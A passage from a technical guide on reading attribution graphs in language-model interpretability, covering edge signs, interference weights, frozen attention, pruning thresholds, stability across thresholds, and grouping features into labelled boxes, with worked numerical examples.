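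The sign on a patched edge depends on the convention. In the removal formula above, a helpful connection has a positive score. If an author reports the raw change in the logit gap, the same connection has a negative score, because removing it shrinks the gap. Wang and colleagues plotted the raw change, so the heads that increased the gap when patched were the ones that normally lowered the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

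An attribution edge also covers only the direct effect, the part that reaches the target without passing through another node. The total effect can be larger, smaller or even opposite in sign. Suppose A has activation 2 and a direct weight of 0.5 to C, so the edge from A to C is +1.0. A also adds 2 to the input of B, which has a weight of −0.75 to C. If the experimenter turns A off and B stays active on its other inputs, C loses 1.0 directly but gains 1.5 because B inhibits it less, so C's input rises by 0.5. This increase doesn't contradict the positive arrow from A to C, which represents only the direct effect.

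Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which nodes the author chose. Wang and colleagues treat a route from an attention head through an MLP to the output as direct because MLPs aren't nodes in their circuit. In an attribution graph, the same route would pass through transcoder features and count as indirect. Merging two nodes or dropping one changes which effects are direct, even though the model stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for an invented acronym, "DAG" for "Digital Analytics Group", has both direct and indirect routes. Features for each word activate "say this letter" features, which lead to the answer, but each group of word features also has its own edge to the answer. This direct edge covers only what attention heads carry to the answer without passing through a later MLP feature.

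### Strong weights that nothing uses

Every pair of features has a virtual weight if the source can write before the target reads, even if the two are never active together. Because millions of features share one residual stream, some of these weights are large by accident, and researchers call them interference weights. If the source is off whenever the target is on, the edge a_s · w is zero in all those cases, so the weight never contributes to the target's activity.

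Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model and found that many linked it to features with no clear connection to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked them on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. A bigger sample might have shown rare cases where they were, so the researchers treat this as suggestive evidence of interference.

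One remedy is to multiply the weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is the average over a large body of text. A weight of 8 between features that never coincide becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the source averages 4 when the target is on, with the strongest target activations counting most. For the game feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjusted number is partly a measure of how often two features occur together, and Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small weights ended up with strong scores.

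The adjustment can also miss inhibition. If a strongly negative weight lets one feature switch another off every time, the two are never active together, so the adjustment gives the weight a score of zero even though it constantly affects the model. It is fairly safe to conclude that a connection between features that are never active together does nothing only when its weight is positive.

Restricting the subject matter can work better. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining weights were interpretable. For instance, features that detect a 6 and a 9 in the final digits feed features for sums that end in 5. An author who wants to draw weights as arrows can restrict the features in the same way, provided the caption limits the claim to that kind of problem.

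### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention makes the edge formula linear, but the resulting graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. It also doesn't show which heads carried an edge, since the formula adds up all the paths.

The "Aunt Sally" prompt is the simplest example of the first loss, since its graph shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why. Most researchers can fill in the missing step from earlier work on induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated phrase the way it went before.

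Guessing is harder with another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The graph traces the answer to features on the option labelled B. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, the only part of the task that requires knowing history. A reader could easily mistake this account of how the model copies a letter for an account of how it recalls a fact.

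Frozen attention can also make an important word look unimportant. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where heads attend, which the method can't trace. A missing arrow in an attribution graph therefore can't support the claim that a word had no effect.

The same omission occurs outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], also treats attention weights as constants. It lists the cause of the attention pattern first among the things its graph does not model.

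### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to recover both missing facts. Their starting point is that a head's attention score, before the scores compete with one another, is a product of two residual streams: x_q at the position doing the looking and x_k at the position being looked at. Each stream is roughly a sum of feature vectors. If x_q = Σ_i a_i u_i and x_k = Σ_j b_j v_j, then

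score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j),

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each side. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Neither feature adds anything through this term without the other.

For each edge, they also compute how much each attention head contributed, called its head loading. Computing these loadings is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can contain a chain of heads. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for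 inputs very close to the prompt under study.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the textbook mechanism, in which an induction head attends to the position just after an earlier copy of the current word. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found more than this. The heads that carried "Sally" seemed to combine two less specific searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already copied "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, which marked it as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues then turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on that token, but only where the chosen heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the attention step itself, because those features were unchanged everywhere else.

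For the World War II question, the heads that led to "B" were responding to "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. These heads always favoured correct answers, but did so more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. Experiments that weakened the features on option B, or added them to the wrong options, supported this explanation. It implies that the model copied the option marked correct, but the graph couldn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

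Another of their prompts shows why it matters which head carries an edge. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive strong input from similar features on the word "banana", so the two graphs don't clearly explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry the edges. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When the researchers turned "yellow" down and "red" up in the signals that determine where these heads attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An arrow that adds up all heads leaves out the part of the computation that determines the answer.

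Pair scores have a gap of their own. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions, so a score of 3 may win on one prompt and lose on another, depending on the competition. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important competitors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) brings the competition into the formula by differentiating through the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. If α_j is the weight on position j and c_j is what that position would contribute to the target at full attention, raising the score at j changes the head's contribution at the rate

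α_j (c_j − Σ_k α_k c_k).

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Sally", where c is 5, and 0.2 on a word where c is 0. The weighted average is 4, so the rates are 0.8 × (5 − 4) = 0.8 for "Sally" and 0.2 × (0 − 4) = −0.8 for the other word. The negative rate means that more attention to the other word would lower the average. But if the head puts all its attention on "Sally", the rate there is 1 × (5 − 5) = 0, even though the match between query and key may be the entire reason it attends there. The rate is zero because a derivative only describes small changes, and a small change in the match doesn't shift attention that is already all on one word.

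Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on connections between tokens, until only 0.22% of them remained active. Its loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. To measure a head's share of an edge, they block that head, recompute the edge and take the difference. A path through two heads counts towards both, so the shares need not add up to the edge. Explaining 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the connection between "large" and "small", compared with more than forty in the original. A figure made this way is much easier to read, but it describes the retrained model. The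 original may spread the same work over more than forty heads for reasons that no longer apply once the penalty is added.

An attention step is awkward to draw because an arrow has two ends and the step has at least three parts. These are the query feature, the key feature it matches and the content that the head copies. Kamath and colleagues keep the arrow and list the pairs of query and key features beside it. The Neuronpedia graphs with attention nodes use Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In these graphs, one arrow from a standard graph can become two arrows with an attention node between them, and the list of pairs belongs to that node.

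These attributions also describe only single prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. On individual examples, the pair scores matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the remaining digits, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried all these years in one fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that the attributions had not indicated.

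### An attribution fits one intervention

The size of an attribution edge is in effect a prediction of how much direct input the target would lose if the source were set to zero. In the earlier example, the source had activation 2 and a combined weight of 0.75, so turning it off should reduce the target's direct input by 1.5 units. With the same edge, other interventions can change that input by a different amount or in the opposite direction. If the experimenter replaces the activation with an average of 1.6, the input falls by only 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If the replacement comes from a prompt where the source has activation 3, the input rises by 0.75.

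In October 2026, Dhawan measured how much this matters in ten trained copies of the fly network. The network is small enough that Dhawan could intervene on all 604 types of connection one at a time and compare the true effects with estimates from edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients. Each intervention replaced a connection's signal with zero, an average from other stimuli, or the signal from a different behaviour.

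Estimates built for zeroing ranked the effects of zeroing well, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The same estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with the effects of replacement with an average. When Dhawan rebuilt them for that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.87. The method worked in both cases, and the low correlation came from comparing estimates built for zeroing with the effects of a different intervention.

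The mismatch did much less harm to the selection of important connections. Of the 20 connections that mattered most under averaging, nearly 10 were also in the top 20 from the estimates built for zeroing, compared with about 13 for the matched estimates. So an arrow can belong in a figure even if its thickness is misleading.

The fly network has no transcoders or attention heads, and Dhawan tested only two behaviours, so the exact correlations may not hold for language models. But the reason for the mismatch also applies to them, because it comes from how an edge's value is calculated. Someone testing an attribution graph by replacing features with their averages can still use the thickest arrows to decide where to start, but should recompute the expected effect sizes for that replacement before judging whether the graph was right.

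## Pruning the graph to a readable size

A graph that includes every computed edge has far too many to read. Pruning ranks the nodes and edges by how much they contribute to the output and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The researcher chooses the cutoff, and that choice can change what the graph appears to show. The standard ranking also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, so pruning can remove everything that opposed the answer and leave only what supported it.

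### How the standard algorithm ranks nodes

An edge's size is a poor guide to its importance, because a large edge may lead to a node that barely affects the output. The method Ameisen and colleagues use therefore follows each node's effects through the whole graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, so that −3 becomes 3.
2. Divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1.
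3. Add up the strengths of all paths from each node to each output. A path's strength is the product of its edges.
4. Average the result over the outputs, weighted by their probabilities. This is the node's influence.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep those at the top, up to 80% of the total.
6. Recalculate on the nodes that remain, score the edges, and keep the top ones up to 98% of the total edge score.

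Step 3 needs some matrix algebra. If A_{s→t} is the signed edge from s to t, as before, the normalised matrix A has the entries

A_ts = |A_{s→t}| / Σ_u |A_{u→t}|,

with one row for each target and one column for each source. The entries of A² are the total strengths of all two-edge paths, those of A³ cover three-edge paths, and so on. Adding them together gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

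where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forward, which limits the length of any path. If output o has probability p_o, the influence of node s is

influence(s) = Σ_o p_o B_os.

This is a weighted average of the rows of B that belong to the outputs. For anyone writing their own code, the paper's prose is a better guide than its pseudocode, which multiplies B by the probabilities from the other side and so averages columns instead of rows. With targets as rows, that would give every node a score of zero, because no edges leave an output.

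An edge's score is its normalised size multiplied by the influence of its target node. An output's influence is set to its probability. A small edge into an influential node can therefore score higher than a larger edge into a less influential one.

Because of the weighting in step 4, influence covers every candidate output, including the wrong ones. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library takes the most likely next tokens until they make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Suppose the correct answer, "Austin", has a probability of 0.6 and "Dallas" has 0.3. A feature that supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" and 50% of the input to "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21, most of it on "Dallas". If the figure is meant to explain why the model preferred one answer to another, it makes more sense to trace the difference between their logits,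 which the library also allows.

### One small graph at two thresholds

A small example graph has a single output L, three features (F1, F2 and F3) and two tokens (E1 and E2). L receives +5 from F1, −3 from F2 and +2 from F3, for a total of 4. F1 gets all its input from E1, and F3 gets all its input from E2. F2 gets a quarter of its input from E1 and the rest from E2.

The absolute inputs to L add up to 10, so the three features have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each token's influence runs through the features it feeds:

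E1: 1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.575
E2: 1 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.575 | 29% |
| F1 | 0.500 | 54% |
| E2 | 0.425 | 75% |
| F2 | 0.300 | 90% |
| F3 | 0.200 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2 because every path runs through one token and one feature and counts towards both. So keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean keeping 80% of the paths.

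At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm keeps E1, F1 and E2. Including F2 would bring the total to 90%, so the algorithm drops F2 and F3. The only path left is E1 → F1 → L, which has half the original path strength. E2 remains in the graph but has lost both its edges. A reader would conclude that the first token produced the output through one supporting feature, that the second token had no effect, and that nothing opposed the answer.

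At 0.95, F2 comes back, with an edge from each token. The graph now shows E1 supporting the output through F1 and E2 opposing it through F2. This is better, because the opposition was real, but the graph overstates E2's net opposition because F3 is missing. If F2's effect is split in proportion to its inputs, E2 contributes −2.25 through F2 and +2 through F3, so its two routes almost cancel.

The visible edges into L add up to +5 in the smaller graph and +2 in the larger one, while the true total is +4. Adding a node made the graph more informative but moved the visible sum further from the true total. The arrows into a node of a pruned graph don't necessarily add up to its input.

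Neither picture's nodes would change if F2's edge were +3 instead of −3, because step 1 discards the sign before the ranking. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. F2 would then have no influence in this graph, so no threshold below 100% would keep it.

Implementations differ on whether to keep the node that takes the total past the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode drops it. *DifFRACT*, which applies the algorithm to an image generator, keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, so F2 would be kept at 0.8. One borderline node rarely matters among thousands, but it can when a few nodes account for much of the influence.

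The edge threshold can also change the graph. At a node threshold of 0.95, the edge from E1 to F2 has just under 5% of the total edge score. The usual 98% edge threshold keeps this edge, but the 95% threshold in Hanna and colleagues' example code removes it. Without it, E1 would seem to have no part in the inhibition. These percentages are shares of only what remains after node pruning, because step 6 rescales each remaining node's inputs to add up to 1.

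The stranded token E2 raises the question of whether a program should keep every token regardless of its influence. Neither Hanna and colleagues' paper nor their package's page specifies whether circuit-tracer does, so anyone planning to argue from a token's presence or absence would need to check the code of the version they used. The choice makes no difference in this example, because both tokens rank high enough to stay. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, describes a pruning procedure that ends by keeping only nodes and edges on a path to the prediction. That would remove E2, which would make the picture tidier but take away the only visible sign that something had been cut.

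### Measuring what pruning removed

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much pruning degrades the graph by counting the pruned nodes as errors and using the same two scores that measure a graph's dependence on error nodes.

For the graph completeness score, let k_t be the share of node t's input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, and g_t the node's influence (or its probability, for an output). Then

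completeness = Σ_t g_t k_t / Σ_t g_t.

The stricter replacement score depends only on where the influence on the output begins:

replacement = token influence / (token influence + error influence).

In the small graph pruned at 0.8, half of L's input comes from F1 and half from pruned features. F1's input is fully explained, so completeness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67, while replacement is 0.5. At 0.95 the scores rise to 0.89 and 0.8. Completeness is higher in both cases because it also counts F1's explained input. Both scores would be the same if F2 supported the answer, so a reader can't tell from them that the missing part opposed it.

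Ameisen and colleagues published the effect of the threshold for one prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented organisation:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts remove many nodes with little loss of completeness. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. At the default, which falls between these steps, the graph is small enough to study, but almost a third of the weighted input to its nodes comes from errors or pruned nodes.

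These numbers don't show that 0.8 is the right threshold. Ameisen and colleagues write that their "choice of thresholds is arbitrary", and that they set the values by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph manageable. That is a reasonable way to choose a working view, but two people could follow the same method on this prompt and publish graphs of 27 and 236 nodes. Before claiming that something played no part in the answer, an author should look for it at a looser threshold, paying particular attention to negative edges.

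Other researchers use other settings. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a default of 0.95, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. According to the paper's glossary, Neuronpedia's completeness score for a subgraph gives credit only to features that the analyst has grouped by hand. A score of 0.7 there doesn't measure the same thing as a score of 0.7 for an automatically pruned graph, so a completeness score needs a label saying which kind of graph it describes.

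### Why the same threshold leaves graphs of different sizes

With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues usually keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The reduction can be much smaller elsewhere. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used the same thresholds on a 14-turn conversation in which a model refused a request, then complied, and then produced degenerate text. Each node stood for one feature over a whole turn, so the graph was already far smaller than one with a node for every token. Pruning reduced it from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. That was still far too many to print, and the researchers then picked a subgraph by hand.

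The size of a pruned graph depends on how evenly influence is spread across the nodes. If pruning keeps 80% of the influence, ten nodes stay when those ten hold 80% of it, but 800 stay when a thousand nodes share it equally. *DifFRACT* studies an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. Pruning cut the graphs for image features from a median of 10,356 nodes to 310. Graphs for text features started with only 4,092 nodes but ended with 493, because influence in the text stream was less concentrated. A large pruned graph may therefore reflect many similar features sharing influence rather than a mechanism with many steps.

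*DifFRACT* also applies the thresholds to each stream separately. Image features dominate the later layers and text features the earlier ones, so a single ranking could remove whole regions of one stream that take part in the computation. The procedure never prunes error nodes, because removing them would hide how much of the target's input the features don't explain. Pruning features still widens the gap between the target's input and the sum of its visible edges. For image features, the average gap rose from 7.9% to 12.4%.

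Researchers often reduce the graph before applying a pruning threshold, because computing the edges into every feature takes too much time or memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and circuit-tracer has the same limit by default. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and repeatedly compute the inputs of the nodes that seem most influential so far, until they have explored a target number of nodes. At each step, they treat the unexplored nodes as errors.

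This early limit affects the final graph. *DifFRACT* compared limits of 500 and 1,500 backward passes on 30 targets, with the same pruning thresholds. At the higher limit, the pruned graphs grew from an average of 317 nodes to 652, but their agreement with ablation experiments improved only slightly. The threshold of "80% of the influence" applied only to the influence the search had reached. *DifFRACT* reports the unexplored remainder as truncation error, separate from the transcoder's errors, so readers can see whether a gap comes from the search limit or a poor dictionary. Authors who limit the search should report the limit alongside the thresholds.

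### Edges that survive many thresholds

If the threshold is arbitrary, one remedy is to try several and see which edges always remain. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turned this into a procedure. It computes one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it under B different pairs of node and edge thresholds. Each edge e then gets a stability score

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B.

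Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges with scores from 0.5 up to 1 "contingent" and treats those below 0.5 as noise.

If both the node and edge thresholds get stricter from one setting to the next, each graph is contained in the previous one, and the consensus is the smallest graph. Parekh therefore pairs stricter node thresholds with looser edge thresholds, and the reverse. One setting keeps few nodes but nearly all their edges (0.6 and 0.99), and another keeps more nodes but fewer of their edges (0.9 and 0.95). With nine such settings, two pruned graphs of the same prompt shared on average only about a third of their combined edges. Parekh chose the settings to differ, but an analyst might plausibly use any of them, so this is good evidence that a single pruned graph depends heavily on its thresholds.

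The tests used 50 prompts for Gemma-2 (2B) and 20 for Llama 3.2 (1B), mostly short questions about capitals, arithmetic and trivia. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. They retained 81% of the full graph's total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. The extra work adds 5.5% to the time needed for one attribution run.

Parekh compared each consensus circuit with equally large sets of edges from the union. With nine settings, the consensus beat the edges with the highest influence on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts, but beat randomly chosen edges on only 37. With five settings, it beat random edges on just 20. The results for Llama were better, at 20 out of 20 prompts with either number of settings. The method therefore replaces the choice of one threshold with the choice of a family of thresholds, and for Gemma that choice mattered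 a great deal.

Parekh also ran a causal test on 20 prompts, using patching to replace the consensus nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched on influence, and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. This is decent evidence that the consensus nodes matter as a group, but it doesn't test the individual edges between them, which the stability score rates.

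There is only weak evidence that an edge's stability indicates how much the edge matters. In an appendix, Parekh reports a rank correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it, which was estimated with an approximate intervention. The analysis used only three nested settings, so the stability score had three possible values and could only be a coarse version of the usual ranking. A finer score might do better.

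More fundamentally, stability across thresholds isn't causal proof because the pruned graphs aren't independent evidence. They all come from the same attribution graph, so a mistake in that graph can appear in every one. If the transcoder skips a step that the model takes, for example, the graph may show the shortcut as a large edge that survives every threshold. Varying the thresholds can't expose this error because it doesn't change the transcoder, the frozen attention or the original model.

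An edge's stability also depends strongly on its influence. Across a grid of 25 pruning settings, edges that survived every setting had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. This is expected when every setting removes the lowest-ranked edges first.

A low score can also mislead. In the small graph above, only one of the node thresholds 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 would keep the edge from F2 to L, so the edge would have a stability of 0.25 and be noise by Parekh's definition. Yet turning F2 off would raise L's input from 4 to 7, a bigger change than turning off F3 would cause. Stability has a narrower use in showing an author which parts of a story depend on the settings. If the story depends on an edge that disappears when the threshold changes slightly, the author should either test that edge in the model or leave it out.

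### Pruning against an adversary

Pruning by influence does not involve running the model without the discarded nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose graphs are made of pieces of the weights, do run the model without the discarded pieces. They found that the size of the graph depends heavily on how they treat those pieces.

Their example is the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the small model they studied gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts responsible, they searched in two ways for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction likely. The simpler way turns off everything outside the set. The stricter way also lets an adversary remove any fraction of each discarded subcomponent, from none to all, in whatever combination harms the prediction most. If the discarded subcomponents don't matter, no combination should do much harm.

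The simpler way left 6 subcomponents and the stricter way left 150. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested both graphs under three treatments of the discarded pieces:

| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded pieces off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that "princess" is female forward through attention, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The graph also correctly predicts "her" on a related prompt where "lady" replaces "princess". A researcher who saw only the first row of the table might conclude that these six pieces were the mechanism and that the rest of the model interfered with it.

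The last row contradicts this. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. Turning everything else off removes those parts too, so the small graph gives "her" a higher probability than the original model does. The same thing happened in the worked example, where pruning F2 left a single path of +5 into an output whose real input was 4. Random removal didn't expose the problem either. Pruning with random amounts instead of an adversary left 14 subcomponents, and the adversary again pushed the probability below 0.0005.

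Two other prompts gave similar results. For "The prince lost his crown", the counts were 6 and 160. For a closing angle bracket after "< u , v", they were 14 and 158.

The team also used the bracket prompt to compare both treatments with an ablation in the original model. They removed the second-layer attention outputs that appear in the larger graph at the last position before the bracket. The probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needed those outputs. Removing the same outputs from the larger graph lowered the probability to 0.021 under the adversary but left it at about 1 when all the discarded pieces were off. A researcher who only tested the graph with the discarded pieces off would have concluded that this layer's attention was unnecessary.

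Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the work that identifies circuits by masking parts of a network. Their evidence comes from three prompts and one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The adversary also probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 6 and 150, because they set the search's penalty on the number of subcomponents to 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one. The small graph's failure in the last row doesn't depend on comparing the two graphs.

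An adversarial test can also be too strict for some purposes. It may find combinations of partial removals that never occur when the model runs normally. A piece that matters only in such a combination may have done little on the actual prompt. The larger graph is still incomplete, since the adversary can lower its prediction from 0.586 to 0.443.

How much to prune the graph depends on the claim it needs to support. Six subcomponents are enough for a caption saying that these parts can produce "her" when the rest of the decomposed model is off. A caption saying that the other parts are irrelevant needs the stricter test, which requires a figure with 150 boxes.

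## Grouping features and naming the groups

A pruned graph usually contains many nodes with nearly the same role. Before drawing the figure, an analyst merges these nodes into one box, called a supernode, and names it. Readers see only the box and its name, so a poor grouping or a wrong name can mislead them even when every edge in the pruned graph is correct.

### Why analysts merge features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and checked which features were active on each. A feature that meant "say 'during'" would have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features from larger transcoders seemed even less general. Each feature may represent a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. That is a reasonable thing to represent, but it is narrower than the step most readers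 want to see.

A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation, so the researchers grouped narrow features by hand instead. With manual grouping, figures for two prompts can each have a box labelled "say 'during'" with different features inside, so the shared label is weak evidence that the model used the same mechanism both times.

In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different letter cases and contexts. For this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so merging them into one "Digital" box loses nothing the explanation needs. If the question were how the model handles capital letters, the same merger would hide the relevant differences between the features.

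### Choosing what goes in a box

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features that activate in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar outputs, and sometimes features with similar incoming or outgoing edges. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. These criteria can conflict, and the researchers chose between them according to "the facet which is important for the claim we are making".

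That is a sensible way to design an illustration, but the researchers chose the boxes partly with the claim in mind, so neat boxes can't count as evidence for it. They also tried clustering features automatically, by what the features write to the model or by their edges, but no method produced all the groupings they wanted. They did not score how well the features in their own boxes fit together and left readers to judge.

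Users of the software are also free to choose the groups and their names. According to the package page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a user holds down the G key, clicks the nodes to merge, and clicks below the new box to type a label.

### The arrow between two boxes

Once features share boxes, the many edges between them have to become one arrow. Ameisen and colleagues compute the arrow from a source box S to a target box T as

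edge(S → T) = Σ_{t∈T} [ f(t) · Σ_{s∈S} A′(t, s) ] / Σ_{t∈T} f(t).

Here s is a node in the source box and t is a node in the target box. A′(t, s) is the edge from s to t as a share of the total absolute input to t, as in the matrix used for pruning. The weight f(t), called frac_external, appears to be the share of t's input that comes from outside its own box. The formula adds up what each target feature receives from the source box, then averages over the target features, giving less weight to those that get most of their input from inside their own box.

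Suppose the "Digital" box feeds a box with two features. The first gets 60% of its input from "Digital" and none from its own box, so its weight is 1. The second gets 80% of its input from the first feature and 10% from "Digital", so its weight is 0.2. The arrow is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.52.

A plain average would give 0.35. The formula discounts the second feature because it mostly repeats the first.

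The formula averages over the target features but sums over the source features. If all the edges are positive, adding a feature to the source box can only strengthen the arrow. An arrow may therefore be thick because the analyst put many features in its source box.

Anyone using the formula also has to decide whether A′ keeps the signs of the edges. The pruning matrix discards them, but the Michael Jordan figure has negative arrows, so the signs must be restored at some point.

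The choice matters most when a box contains features that oppose each other. Suppose two features respond to the name "Jordan", one mainly in sports writing and the other mainly in news about the country. The first has an edge of +4 to the output "basketball", and the second an edge of −3. Everything else contributes +3, so the output's total input is 4 and its total absolute input is 10.

The two features belong in one box if features are grouped by similar contexts. If the analyst adds their values with signs, the arrow from that box is (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the name "Jordan" hardly matters. If the analyst ignores the signs, the arrow is 0.7, and the name wrongly appears to supply most of the support for "basketball". Splitting the box gives one arrow of +0.4 and another of −0.3, which shows that the two senses of the name have opposite effects on "basketball".

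An experiment on the merged box would not reveal the mistake. Turning both features off lowers the output's direct input only from 4 to 3, which seems to confirm that the box is unimportant. Turning off the first feature alone lowers it to 0, and turning off the second alone raises it to 7. Before merging, an analyst should therefore check the signs of the individual edges to every target in the figure, because two features' edges can have the same sign for one output and opposite signs for another.

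### Box size and steering strength

The number of features in a box also affects how experiments on it turn out. In the acronym figure, the box "say D_" contains six features and the box "say _A" contains only one (the underscore stands for any letter). Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each box by steering its features to −1 times their normal activation. At that strength, suppressing "say _A" barely changed the logit for "DAG", but steering its feature to −5 times its normal activation had an effect.

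If every feature supplied 0.5 units to its target, steering a group of six by a factor of −1 would lower the target's input by 6 units, while steering a single feature by the same factor would lower it by 1. The experimenter would have to steer the single feature by a factor of −11 to get the same 6-unit change. A figure that prints the effect of the same factor beside each box could therefore make the two boxes look very different, even if they matter equally per feature.

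Box size is only part of the explanation, because the "say _A" feature also affects the answer less directly, mainly through another box, "say DA_". But a reader who knows neither the number of features nor the steering factor can't tell a weak mechanism from a small box. They could also mistake a large box for a strong mechanism, since an analyst who keeps adding features to a box will probably get a large effect eventually. A fair comparison needs a control group with the same number of features.

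### Labels as claims

Analysts name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but they generally found human labels more reliable. A label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active and what it does, often based on only a few dozen passages.

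Arithmetic is one of the few subjects where researchers can check such labels thoroughly, by plotting a feature's activity on all 10,000 two-digit problems. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on the passages alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because the text after the feature became active tended to contain such sums. The plot showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The passages fitted both labels, which differ only for sums such as 7 + 8 that end in 5 without adding a 6 and a 9.

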